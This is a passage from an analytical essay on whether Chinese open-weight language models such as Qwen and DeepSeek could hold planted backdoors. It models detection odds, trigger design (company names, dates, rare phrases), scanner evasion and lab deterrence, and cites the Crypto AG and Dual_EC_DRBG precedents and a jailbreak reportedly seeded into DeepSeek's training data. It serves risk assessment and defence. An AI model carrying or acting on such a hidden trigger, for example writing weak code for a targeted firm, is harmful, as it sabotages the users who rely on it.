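The next steps would also be harder. Once Freund raised the alarm, other programmers could study the code, work out what it did and return to an earlier version. They could also compare the published program with the readable code it was supposed to come from, a check Tanveer lists for such software. For most Chinese models, nobody outside the lab can do the equivalent, which is to repeat the training from the original data and see whether it produces the same weights. Someone who saw Qwen write one weak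 password reset would probably report it as an ordinary bug.

### Which backdoors scrutiny makes risky

A lab would risk exposure if it planted a fixed phrase that triggered the same striking output every time. Microsoft's scanner is good at finding that kind of backdoor in smaller models, and a user might find it first by typing part of the phrase. The risk is also high if the trigger is a common word, or if the model does something that ordinary security tools record, such as sending files to the same outside address. One user with good logs could then expose the backdoor. An outsider who adds a backdoor to a copy of Qwen also faces the risk that investigators will compare the copy with Alibaba's original.

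Scrutiny is much less effective against something like the Brindle Freight backdoor in a lab's own first release. The trigger is a name that few people would ever type, but the targeted customer would enter it without any help from the attacker. The harm is a kind of mistake that coding models routinely make. There is no clean version of the model to compare it with, and the lab could run every public scanner before release and keep training until none detected anything. Khilar's experiment suggests that this can have very little downside for the attacker, at least in small models and against one scanner.

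But the lab could do this only with the scanners that existed at the time. After release, other people would keep improving their detection methods while the weights stayed the same. Haselhorst and colleagues' failed attempt to evade their own scanner suggests that hiding from every method may be harder than hiding from one. Even a well-hidden trigger would therefore carry some risk of discovery as long as people kept copies. Nobody can yet reliably estimate that risk for the largest models.

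## How much should the lack of a discovery reassure us?

The lack of a discovery is good evidence that a major Chinese model has no planted trigger if one would probably have come to light by now, but weak evidence if it would probably have stayed hidden. A short calculation quantifies the difference, although some of its inputs have to be estimated by judgment.

### How to weigh a failed search

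The calculation needs two inputs. The first, p, is the probability that a model has a backdoor, as judged before anyone searches it. The second, d, is the detection probability, the chance that the checks people actually made would have found a backdoor if there were one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the probability that the model has a backdoor even though nobody found one:

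p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the probability that there is a backdoor and the checks missed it. The denominator is the numerator plus the probability that there is no backdoor, because the checks would also find nothing in that case, barring false alarms.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a backdoor, so p is 10 percent. If d is 90 percent, the checks expose 90 of those models and miss 10. Nobody has found anything in 910 models, and 10 of them have a backdoor, which is about 1.1 percent. If d is only 20 percent, the checks miss 80 backdoors among 980 apparently clean models, or about 8.2 percent. These inputs are illustrations, since nobody has measured p or d for the major Chinese releases. Other starting points give very different answers:

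| Probability before the search (p) | Afterward, if d is 90 percent | Afterward, if d is 20 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.1 percent | 8.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 9.1 percent | 44.4 percent |

With a low d, people who disagreed before the search should disagree almost as much after it.

Researchers have searched more than once. If ten checks each had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a backdoor, together they would have had an 89 percent chance. But the chances don't combine this way when the checks share a blind spot. If all ten could succeed only when a tester happened to type the trigger, and no tester had a reason to type it, ten checks would be hardly better than one.

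The clean record also covers many models, which gives skeptics a better argument than their usual one. Suppose Chinese labs had planted triggers in ten releases, each with an independent 20 percent chance of discovery by now. The chance that all ten would still be secret is about 11 percent, so the record would be fairly good evidence against a widespread practice. If each trigger had only a 2 percent chance of discovery, however, the chance that all ten would still be secret rises to about 82 percent. Neither figure is much help in assessing the fear of a single operation in a single model.

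### Why millions of users may never type the trigger

Drug researchers face a similar problem when a side effect never appears in a clinical trial. They use the "rule of three", which entered the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If an event doesn't occur in n random trials, they can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. An event with rate r has a probability of (1 − r)^n of never occurring in n trials, and this falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. A million random prompts without a failure would therefore give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

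That limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested. To set a limit for one age group, medical researchers have to count only the patients in that group. Likewise, if 300 of the million prompts came from shipping companies, the failure rate for shipping companies could still be as high as 1 percent. If none of them mentioned Brindle Freight, the test sets no limit on the failure rate for that company. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. A million coding prompts provide little reassurance if the tester checks only whether the code runs.

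Random phrases add almost nothing, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 7.6 × 10^25 sequences of five tokens.

Real users don't type at random, so they test some kinds of input much more thoroughly than others. *Missing data as data* compares two cities. If 99 percent of residents in one city report no burglaries, there are probably few or none, but the same report from only 10 percent of residents in the other is much less reassuring. The users of a popular model resemble the 99 percent for common words and ordinary requests, but they have tried almost none of the five-token strings that could be a secret trigger.

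Rare behavior can also escape testers who use the right prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, but complied at least once with 63.9 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, generated 50 million answers per prompt so that a one-in-100,000 behavior would appear about 500 times. They then tested methods for finding such behavior with less computation, but none was both efficient and accurate.

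Running each prompt more times would help detect rare accidents like the upload attempt that Cohere reported. But a planted trigger usually works reliably on the right prompt and not at all on others, so repeating an innocent prompt 10,000 times reveals nothing about it. Searching for the right prompt is harder, and a failed search can make it look as if there is no trigger. For the rarest behaviors, a method that searches possible inputs often finds none that produce the behavior and wrongly estimates its probability as zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

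Examining the weights raises d for some kinds of backdoor, as Khilar showed in small models. But most such experiments use backdoors that researchers added by simple fine-tuning. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a model tampered with so crudely would be unlikely to reach production, so laboratory success rates may not carry over. Detection also depends on what auditors can access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted. Teams with both the weights and the training data found it, and the team that could only send prompts did not. Outsiders who examine a Chinese model have the weights but not the data, so their chances are probably in between.

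One reported case qualifies the claim that nobody has found a planted trigger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. If this is right, a major Chinese model did contain a planted backdoor, but an outsider put it there, and it helped users misuse the model rather than harming them. The report's source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the news came from the person who planted the backdoor and not from an auditor who discovered it, which is a small piece of evidence for a low d.

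### Broad triggers and narrow ones

The argument so far favors the worriers, but an attacker can't have a trigger that is both very secret and very useful. Dave Banerjee discusses this tradeoff in an essay for The Substrate, a newsletter by IAPS's compute policy team. The essay opens with a scenario set in late 2028, in which Chinese intelligence has poisoned the training data of an American coding agent so that it adds subtle security bugs whenever it recognizes American code. Banerjee doubts this would go unnoticed, because a "trigger-happy" backdoor responds to so many situations that somebody could easily set it off in testing before release.

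In that scenario the developer is honest and wants to find the problem. A lab that planted its own trigger would keep quiet, so customers or outside researchers would have to discover it. But a broad trigger would give them many chances to notice it. Hirundo needed only 190 apps per customer to measure an 11-point gap between two defense contractors, and a trigger that responded to every American contractor would probably cause a bigger gap.

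A rough calculation shows how much more likely people are to discover a backdoor with a broad trigger than one with a narrow trigger. Suppose people give a model 10 billion tasks, and one triggered task in a million leads somebody to recognize the backdoor. A trigger that responds to one task in a thousand will go off 10 million times. About ten people should then recognize the backdoor, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 20,000. If the trigger goes off only in the 1,000 tasks that one firm gives the model, the chance that anybody recognizes the backdoor is about 1 in 1,000. These inputs are invented too, but the contrast would remain even if they were very different.

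The narrow trigger has another drawback for the attacker. If a model writes insecure code only when it reads the text "var_47", as in Banerjee's example, then only projects that contain this text are at risk. The attacker has to get the text into the model's input, perhaps by adding it to code in a system that spies have already penetrated. Using a company's name as the trigger, as in the Brindle Freight example, avoids this problem, but then the attacker must choose the target before training and hope that it adopts the model. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a backdoor that needs two cues at once, such as signs of an American codebase and a certain company's name. Requiring the second cue keeps the backdoor from activating during the developer's tests.

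If the trigger is a future date, ordinary use before then doesn't test for it, so years of clean service are no evidence against it. A model has no clock and learns the date from its prompt, where many applications put it. Once the date arrives, the backdoor could activate for everyone at once, so people would probably notice quickly, though perhaps too late. The attacker also can't know how many customers will still be using the model by then. Testers have an advantage because they can type any date into a prompt, and ten years contain only about 3,650 dates. They still need to recognize the harmful behavior when they see it.

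Training data may contain no obvious sign of a date trigger. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples matching the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator of the first film, the opposite of what it had learned.

Names are harder to guess than dates but far easier than random tokens. A well-funded tester could ask for login code on behalf of 100,000 companies and agencies and compare the results. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026), a follow-up about models that secretly serve someone's interests, lists this kind of search as one of the defenders' advantages. The list of people or states that a model might secretly serve is short enough to check. Models from different companies are also unlikely to share a hidden loyalty, so testers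 can use one model to check another.

In the first essay, Banerjee also suggests a way around the trade-off, but calls it a quick take and hasn't fully tested it. If millions of agents shared a base model and exchanged messages, one triggered agent could pass the trigger phrase to others, and a narrow trigger could spread like a computer worm. The trigger would then be much less secret, but possibly only after it had done broad damage.

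The lack of a discovery should therefore shift our concern toward backdoors with narrow triggers. Suppose the 10 percent prior consists of 5 percent for a broad trigger, which a search would detect 90 percent of the time, and 5 percent for a narrow one, which it would detect 5 percent of the time. After a failed search, the probability of a broad trigger falls to about 0.5 percent, while that of a narrow one stays at about 5 percent. The total probability of a backdoor nearly halves, and narrow triggers account for almost all of what remains.

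### Where the starting estimate comes from

Nobody can estimate p by counting backdoored models, because the count would leave out any backdoors that haven't been found. People therefore estimate it from comparisons, but they don't all choose the same ones.

Kaplan starts with a cryptographic random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA designed and NIST approved in 2006. Anyone who knew a secret number linking two of its constants could predict its output. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible, but evidence that it was real didn't emerge until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. In the meantime, companies shipped the generator in trusted products, and in 2012 somebody changed one of the constants in Juniper's firewalls to exploit the same weakness. Kaplan doesn't treat the whole story as definitively confirmed, but the story suggests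 that a government agency may weaken a product its own country relies on, and that six years can pass between a well-founded suspicion and good evidence.

Someone who has this case in mind will choose a higher p than someone who thinks of ordinary software companies, which rarely sabotage their own products. Banerjee knows of only two successful cases of states sabotaging each other's technology: the CIA's Operation Merlin, which fed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, and Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. These cases don't settle the choice of p either, because such operations might be rare or the best ones might stay secret. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers on AI models, but add that states have limited resources and risk retaliation if someone traces an attack to them. The choice of p also depends on the lab's own motives.

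Some disagreements about p arise because people are estimating different probabilities. The probability that some Chinese model has a backdoor is higher than the probability that the latest Qwen has one, and the probability that Qwen has one aimed at a particular hospital is lower still. A reader who combines the first probability with the hospital's potential losses will greatly overestimate the hospital's risk.

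It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Someone who chooses a p of 1 percent because nobody has ever found a backdoor has already taken the failed searches into account, so using Bayes' rule to lower it again for the same searches would be a mistake.

### Who has to prove what?

Skeptics object that this kind of reasoning can keep any suspicion alive. Semgrep, a security company, reports in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but also no reliable way to check for such backdoors. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, says that because training data is kept secret, nobody can conclusively show that a model would never add backdoors to code. A skeptic can reply that if no test could ever clear a model, the suspicion isn't a finding about that model.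 Anyone who makes the accusation should be able to say what result would make them less suspicious. Otherwise they are counting every oddity as confirmation while ignoring every clean test. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) avoids this mistake by accepting that the upload attempt in Cohere's incident was real without treating it as proof of a backdoor.

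This is a good argument against treating a suspicion as an established fact, but it doesn't show that the probability of a backdoor is zero. The claim that a model has a hidden trigger is hard to disprove, but it is still meaningful because one working example would prove it. The lab could also make the claim easier to test. Banerjee suggests running a model's entire training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehavior, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and outsiders would need assurance that the dataset was complete and unaltered. But only the lab can supply the data, so it is odd to blame outsiders for not producing proof.

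Skeptics also sometimes overstate what the searches show. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* concludes that Chinese models pose fundamentally the same technical challenges as the American models Llama and Gemma. But it relies partly on HiddenLayer's checks of DeepSeek-R1, which could have found a secret trigger only by accident.

Caution can be justified even if a backdoor is unlikely. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that a model has a backdoor aimed at a certain bank, and that an attack would cost the bank $5 billion. The expected loss is $5 million, so the bank could reasonably pay up to that much to remove the risk. A florist who uses the same model to write advertisements has little to lose and is an unlikely target.

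Waiting for proof can also be expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay for its removal. The comparison is imperfect because a company can usually replace a model more easily than a network of radio masts, but it fits better where a model has been built into many products and nobody has kept track of them.

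A weakness of caution is that people can justify almost any ban by imagining a large enough disaster. The bank should compare the Chinese model's risk with that of its replacement, and include the cost of switching. If the replacement carried the same 0.1 percent risk, the bank would gain nothing by switching.

The two sides often have different decisions in mind. Publicly accusing Alibaba of sabotaging Qwen requires positive evidence, and the lack of a discovery is a strong reason not to do so. But a defense agency choosing a model for secret work can turn down a supplier it can't check without proving anything against it, much as it would turn down a job applicant whose history it couldn't verify.

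Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes a rule under which governments could require every developer's models, whatever the developer's country, to be tested before and after release as a condition of market access. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would be fairer than suspicion based on nationality, and it might catch a backdoor triggered by many ordinary requests, but a model with a backdoor triggered by one company's name could pass every test.

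## Would a Chinese lab risk its reputation by planting a backdoor?

Skeptics think Chinese labs would not want to plant a backdoor, because a proven one would drive away the users whom Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai hope to win by publishing their weights. This argument is persuasive for a company that makes its own decisions and bears the consequences of its mistakes, but less so for one that may have to take orders from somebody else.

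### What the labs gain by giving models away

Labs earn nothing from free downloads, so they hope that some users will later pay for something else. Alibaba has the most to sell them. Stanford HAI reports that Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, markets Qwen to businesses as an "AI operating system" and cites HP and AstraZeneca as clients. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship language model, which may bring Alibaba more cloud customers across Southeast Asia.

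DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with clients who run the models on their own computers or another company's. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had reportedly adopted versions of DeepSeek's models. Moonshot gives away Kimi K2 but asks for credit from commercial users with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Two American products, Cursor's coding model and a new legal model from the company Harvey, started from Kimi, according to Luria.

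Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that other Chinese startups also learned from DeepSeek's sudden fame that an open release can attract investors and engineers. American export controls leave the labs short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training their next model. Users who run the weights on their own hardware reduce that load.

The Chinese government also benefits from the models' good reputation. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". China's diplomats present open models as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed systems, particularly in Africa. Webster adds that people who build on Chinese technology may think better of China, and that cheap models pressure American companies to lower their prices. If a backdoor were discovered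 in one lab's model, it would cast doubt on the models of every other Chinese lab, so China would lose more than the company responsible.

Beijing's support has limits, though. Xi's next point in the same speech was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and Webster has no doubt that the government could stop companies from releasing weights if it wanted to. Some analysts whom Shen (2026) interviewed for the South China Morning Post expect restrictions as the models become more dangerous. This prospect matters because a lab that expected open releases to end next year would worry less about a scandal damaging its reputation in five years' time.

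### Citigroup's judgment of Alibaba

In November 2025, investors had to decide how much Alibaba would risk after the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing it of giving the Chinese military technical support for operations against targets in the United States. The memo also accused the company of handing over customers' IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records, according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025). The Financial Times could not verify the claims, and Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) notes that the memo gave no details of the targets. Alibaba called the allegations "completely false".

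Citigroup's analysts told investors to buy Alibaba shares if the price fell, and wrote that the company would not do anything that could jeopardize its reputation or its duty to shareholders. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, recounts this in the Taipei Times and allows that it "might be true". *Citi Keeps Buy Rating on Alibaba (BABA) Despite White House Memo* (Rahman, 2025) reports that the analysts kept their target price of $218 and considered the memo a short-term problem for the shares.

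Citigroup's analysts made the skeptics' argument with money at stake, but they were forecasting a share price. They could have been right to recommend the shares even if the memo was entirely accurate, provided that Washington did little about it. They also inferred what Alibaba would do from what would be good for Alibaba, which is a reasonable way to choose a starting estimate but isn't evidence of what the company did. The memo concerned data and military support, and didn't accuse Alibaba of tampering with Qwen.

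### When the threat of exposure is enough

The deterrence argument can be written as an inequality. Let d be the detection probability, a the chance that people who found the backdoor could prove that the lab had planted it, L the lab's loss if they did, and G what the lab would gain from planting it. The threat of exposure is enough to deter the lab only if

d × a × L > G

Suppose that d is 20 percent, a is 50 percent, and proof would cost the lab $10 billion. The expected loss is then a tenth of that, or $1 billion. A lab that had no scruples and cared only about average outcomes would find planting a backdoor worthwhile for any gain above $1 billion. These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative, but they show how much the expected loss depends on the type of backdoor.

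| Backdoor | d | a | How many times the gain the loss must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common trigger, sends files to one fixed address | 90 percent | 90 percent | 1.2 |
| The example above | 20 percent | 50 percent | 10 |
| One company's name, causes an ordinary coding mistake | 5 percent | 10 percent | 200 |

Skeptics tend to imagine the first row, where a scandal is almost certain. A competent saboteur would aim for the last.

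The formula leaves out some of the lab's risk, because the discovery of a backdoor would hurt the lab even if nobody could prove who was responsible. If a discovery without such proof cost the lab $3 billion, the expected loss in the main example would rise from $1 billion to $1.3 billion. A startup with one important product might also refuse to take a small chance of ruin for almost any sum.

The skeptics' best point is that the gain from a backdoor, G, is normally close to zero. Weak login code at an American shipping company is worthless to Alibaba's shareholders. Even a tiny expected loss should deter a lab that would gain nothing, so it is hard to believe that DeepSeek or Moonshot would plant a backdoor for commercial reasons. The gain becomes large only when a government wants the access.

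### When the state gains and the lab pays

An intelligence service that got into a defense contractor's systems would keep what it found there, while the lab would lose the customers. The service might go ahead even if China as a whole lost more than it gained, because lost cloud sales don't come out of the service's budget.

The service could pay the lab, but it could also punish the lab for refusing. If R is the expected loss from refusing, the lab has to compare its expected loss from exposure with G + R. A lab that expected to lose $1 billion through exposure and $2 billion through official retaliation would comply even if it gained nothing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues in a press release (*Moolenaar*, 2025) that Alibaba must give the party sensitive data and software vulnerabilities or face "serious consequences, just like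 Jack Ma did". Ma, who co-founded Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for months after criticizing Chinese regulators in 2020, and the regulators stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant.

Critics of Chinese technology also usually cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require such help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. However, Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of organizations, and Article 27 allows people to report abuses of power.

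Article 25, which gets less attention, provides for compensation when people or organizations suffer property losses because they helped. It is unclear whether this would cover a lab's lost customers, but if it did, the state would be reducing L as well as raising R.

The law does not mention backdoors, and lawyers disagree about whether it could compel a company to install one. The main dispute was over Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, which commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm concluded that no law empowers the authorities to demand backdoors and that the law does not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put these conclusions to other lawyers. Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, called the first one "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question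 of how Huawei has to cooperate. Wang Congwei of the Beijing firm Jingshi said that the company "cannot refuse". Huawei also cited a review of the opinion by the London firm Clifford Chance, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that the review carried a disclaimer that it should not be read as a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Scholars also disagree. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads Articles 7 and 14 as a shift from defense to offense, since older laws mostly told citizens to help stop foreign spies. Tanner found no explicit right to refuse a request and no definition of "obstruct", so a company can't tell whether declining to help would count. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University has replied that Article 7 permits only defensive work. Jeremy Daum, writing on China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that it was ever meant to make companies gather information,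 and noted that the penalties apply to obstruction, not to a failure to help.

Daum also conceded that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the law says, and the two camps nearly agree on this. Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Yang that if the state asks for something, "you'll face consequences if you don't", legal or otherwise. Yang found no public example of a company resisting such a request, other than by leaving China. When Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2018, its stated worry was "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", according to The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. The law is therefore reasonable evidence that a lab could not easily refuse a request, but not that anyone has made one.

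### People who don't share the lab's losses

Someone at the lab might plant a backdoor without its managers ever learning of it. Researchers have created working backdoors with a few hundred poisoned documents or fewer than 100 training examples, few enough for one employee to add without approval. That employee might work for Chinese or foreign intelligence or a criminal group, and would be risking a job rather than a company. Outsiders have even less at stake. The person who reportedly slipped a jailbreak into DeepSeek-R1's training data through public code repositories had no reason to care about DeepSeek's reputation.

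Fear of scandal still helps against such people, because it gives the lab a reason to vet its staff and filter its data. But the more a lab fears scandal, the more tempted it may also be to keep quiet about what it finds. A lab that discovered an employee's backdoor in a model with millions of downloads could announce it and accept the damage to its reputation, or fix the problem in the next version and say nothing.

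A lab can also deny intent. Some models wrote weaker code for certain customers, and Qwen attempted an upload to Beijing. Both incidents probably have innocent explanations, but a guilty lab could offer the same ones, and outsiders would have no training records to contradict it. For a backdoor that imitates common mistakes, a 50 percent chance of attribution is a high estimate.

### Crypto AG

The longest known operation of this kind involved Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines. It supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Daily Sabah (2020). The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly became its equal owners on June 12, 1970, according to Crypto Museum. They rigged the machines so they could easily read customers' messages. In the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign communications that American codebreakers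 processed for intelligence came from these machines.

The agencies controlled hiring, product design and sales targets, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald. Most employees apparently had no idea, Gizmodo reports. Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, yet the firm went on selling machines for another quarter of a century.

The BND pulled out in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, while the CIA carried on and sold the company's assets only in 2018, according to The Daily Beast. Both partners knew the same facts and faced a similar risk, but only the BND was deterred. Reporters revealed the operation in February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase. The CIA had already sold the company by then, so when Switzerland suspended export licenses for the successor firms, much of the commercial damage fell on people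 who had since bought into the business.

The threat of exposure deters a company less if exposure is far off, even when it is certain. A company that discounts future losses by 5 percent a year counts a loss 50 years away at less than a tenth of its full value, and few executives plan that far ahead.

The comparison with AI labs fails in several ways, most of which favor the skeptics. The CIA owned Crypto AG, so the agency could choose to risk the firm's reputation. Alibaba has public shareholders and Moonshot has private investors, and both companies would be risking their own reputations. The agencies also got secrets from Crypto AG's machines every day, because customers sent their messages over radio and cables, where anyone could intercept them. A model that runs on a private machine transmits nothing by itself, so an attacker who used it to plant weak code would still have to find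 the finished software and break into it. Crypto AG's customers also had reason to trust a supplier from a neutral country, whereas many of Qwen's biggest potential targets already distrust it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The other precedent, the NSA's random number generator, is closer to an open-weight model because its design was public, including the two constants that the NSA had supplied. Encryption software uses such generators to create its keys. This one combined a hidden number with each constant, used one result to update the hidden number, and output most of the other. An eavesdropper who knew the secret relation between the constants could use the output to calculate the next hidden number, and every key after that. The output omitted only 16 bits, so the eavesdropper had to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

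Public scrutiny was good at detecting the backdoor in this case but bad at attributing it, so in the inequality, d was high but a stayed low for the six years between the Microsoft researchers' warning and Snowden's leak. NIST removed the generator from its recommendations in 2014, eight years after approving it.

Exposure damaged NIST's standing with cryptographers, but the security company RSA had to answer to customers because it had made the generator the default in one of its products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software. Several speakers withdrew from its next annual conference, but the company survived.

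If RSA's denial is true, concern for its reputation couldn't have deterred it, because the company didn't know it was taking a risk. A Chinese lab could find itself in the same position if a government body gave it training data that looked useful but was designed to plant a backdoor.

This comparison is also limited. Dual_EC_DRBG was a short piece of mathematics, and two people could prove exactly how a backdoor in it would work without knowing whether there was one. Nobody can do that with billions of weights, so there might never be well-founded suspicion of an AI backdoor. But anyone who discovers the trigger in a published model can use it, including against Chinese users if it works on them, while only the holder of the secret relation could exploit the original generator. An intelligence service that cares about its own country's security therefore has some reason to avoid such a backdoor.

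Together, the two cases rule out the claim that no sensible organization would run the risk.

### What unproven accusations have already cost

Some distrust has already hurt Chinese labs financially, though no one has proved a backdoor. Alibaba's American shares fell 4.2 percent after the report on the White House memo, before recovering part of the loss, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. Stanford HAI put the company's market value at about $380 billion a few weeks later, so the initial fall was worth around $16 billion.

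In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, which shuts firms out of American defense contracts. Alibaba sued. In its petition, the company called the damage significant because it depends on the trust of its American partners, and said it was already losing backers in the United States (Tang, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). It told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the listing "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains" (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Alibaba has good reason to stress the harm because it wants a judge to remove it from the list, but its claim fits the skeptics' view that reputation matters to the company. DeepSeek lost federal civilian agencies as customers when the Department of Homeland Security made its order public in October.

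Ordinary developers have been much harder to deter. Fedasiuk estimates that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, even though officials and security firms repeatedly warned about them that year. Luria adds that Thomson Reuters built an in-house model on Qwen. So far, the labs have lost some investors and government work because of suspicion, but few of the developers who download their models for free.

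Existing suspicion weakens deterrence because a proven backdoor can't drive away customers who have already left. If distrust has already driven away 40 percent of the business that a proven backdoor would destroy, L falls from $10 billion to $6 billion in the main example, and the expected loss falls from $1 billion to $600 million. A lab also gains less from being honest if its critics assume the worst. The intelligence law has added to the suspicion. Foreign governments responded to it by scrutinizing Chinese companies in general, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), so even a lab that has never received an improper request faces scrutiny because it might receive one.

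The remaining trust is still valuable. If proof of a backdoor wiped out 30 percent of Alibaba's market value, shareholders would lose about $114 billion, seven times their initial paper loss after the memo. But if the chance of such proof emerging were one in ten, a figure invented for illustration, the expected loss would be about $11 billion. That is less than shareholders initially lost over the memo, a leaked accusation that Alibaba denies.

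Bans can also reduce what a backdoor would gain, so they don't necessarily make sabotage more tempting. A backdoor in Qwen is useless against a defense contractor that doesn't run Qwen. If the Pentagon and its suppliers avoid Chinese models while hotels, shops and startups keep using them, the intelligence service loses the targets it most wants, but the lab keeps most of the business it is afraid to lose. A ban on all American users would remove more targets, but the lab would then have no American customers whose trust it needed to protect, and copies of the weights would still be in use.

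## Are closed American models any easier to trust?

Companies that give up Qwen often replace it with a closed American model such as Claude or ChatGPT. Outsiders largely can't check how Anthropic and OpenAI trained these models either, so skeptics argue that it is inconsistent to distrust Alibaba for the same secrecy. But this shared secrecy doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally likely to contain a backdoor, or that either kind is safe.

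### The missing training data

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the OLMo family of models, made an early version of the argument in May 2025 in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. He reported that far more Western companies than people realized would not use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines. He had once found this hard to accept, because weights can't send anything back to the lab that made them, but he came to see a reason for it. Nobody had evidence of Chinese tampering or proof that there was none, and a lab could not fully reassure customers without releasing its training data. Lambert thought the models of the time were very likely safe, but added that many people expected this to change as AI became more important to geopolitics.

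Willison's remark that backdoors in a model's code can never be ruled out comes from a short post about Lambert's article. Willison wrote that the problem remains "even if a model is open weights", which implies that a closed model would be even harder to clear. Lambert's preferred solution was OLMo, whose developers also publish the training data, and he admitted his bias. At the time, OLMo was about as good as Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba had already replaced.

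James Landay of Stanford says in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026) that "American labs and Chinese labs alike" let people run their models without giving them a reason to trust those models. He also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Park and Shih (2026), in *Open Source AI Is Back*, describe how a foreign government might influence an American model without the developer's knowledge. Western labs buy training examples labeled by people on crowdsourcing platforms such as Mercor and Surge, where journalists have reported minimal vetting. A hostile state could have its own people do some of this labeling. Labs also train on Reddit, which has a history of foreign influence campaigns. Park and Shih, who write for a venture capital firm, stress that nobody has proved any of this happened.

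Some evidence suggests that Beijing's views reach American models, though not through a hidden trigger. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus favored Beijing's positions more when they answered in Chinese than when they answered in English. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it, because models trained on Chinese text learn from a lot of material that censors have shaped.

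### What a customer can check

Secrecy about training is only one thing that matters to a customer. The table compares a Chinese open-weight model that a company runs on its own machines with a closed American model that it uses over the internet.

| | Chinese open-weight model, self-hosted | Closed American service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to weights | Anyone can inspect them | Only the developer and its licensed hosts |
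| Freezing a version | The customer can keep the file indefinitely | The developer decides when to retire it |
| Silent changes | The file stays the same unless someone replaces it | Possible, and hard for a customer to detect |
| Where data goes | Stays on the customer's machines | Goes to the developer or host |
| Isolation from the network | Possible | Normally impossible |
| Outside testing | Needs nobody's permission | Prompts only, unless the developer allows more |
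| Contract and liability | Usually a free license with no warranty | A contract that American courts can enforce |
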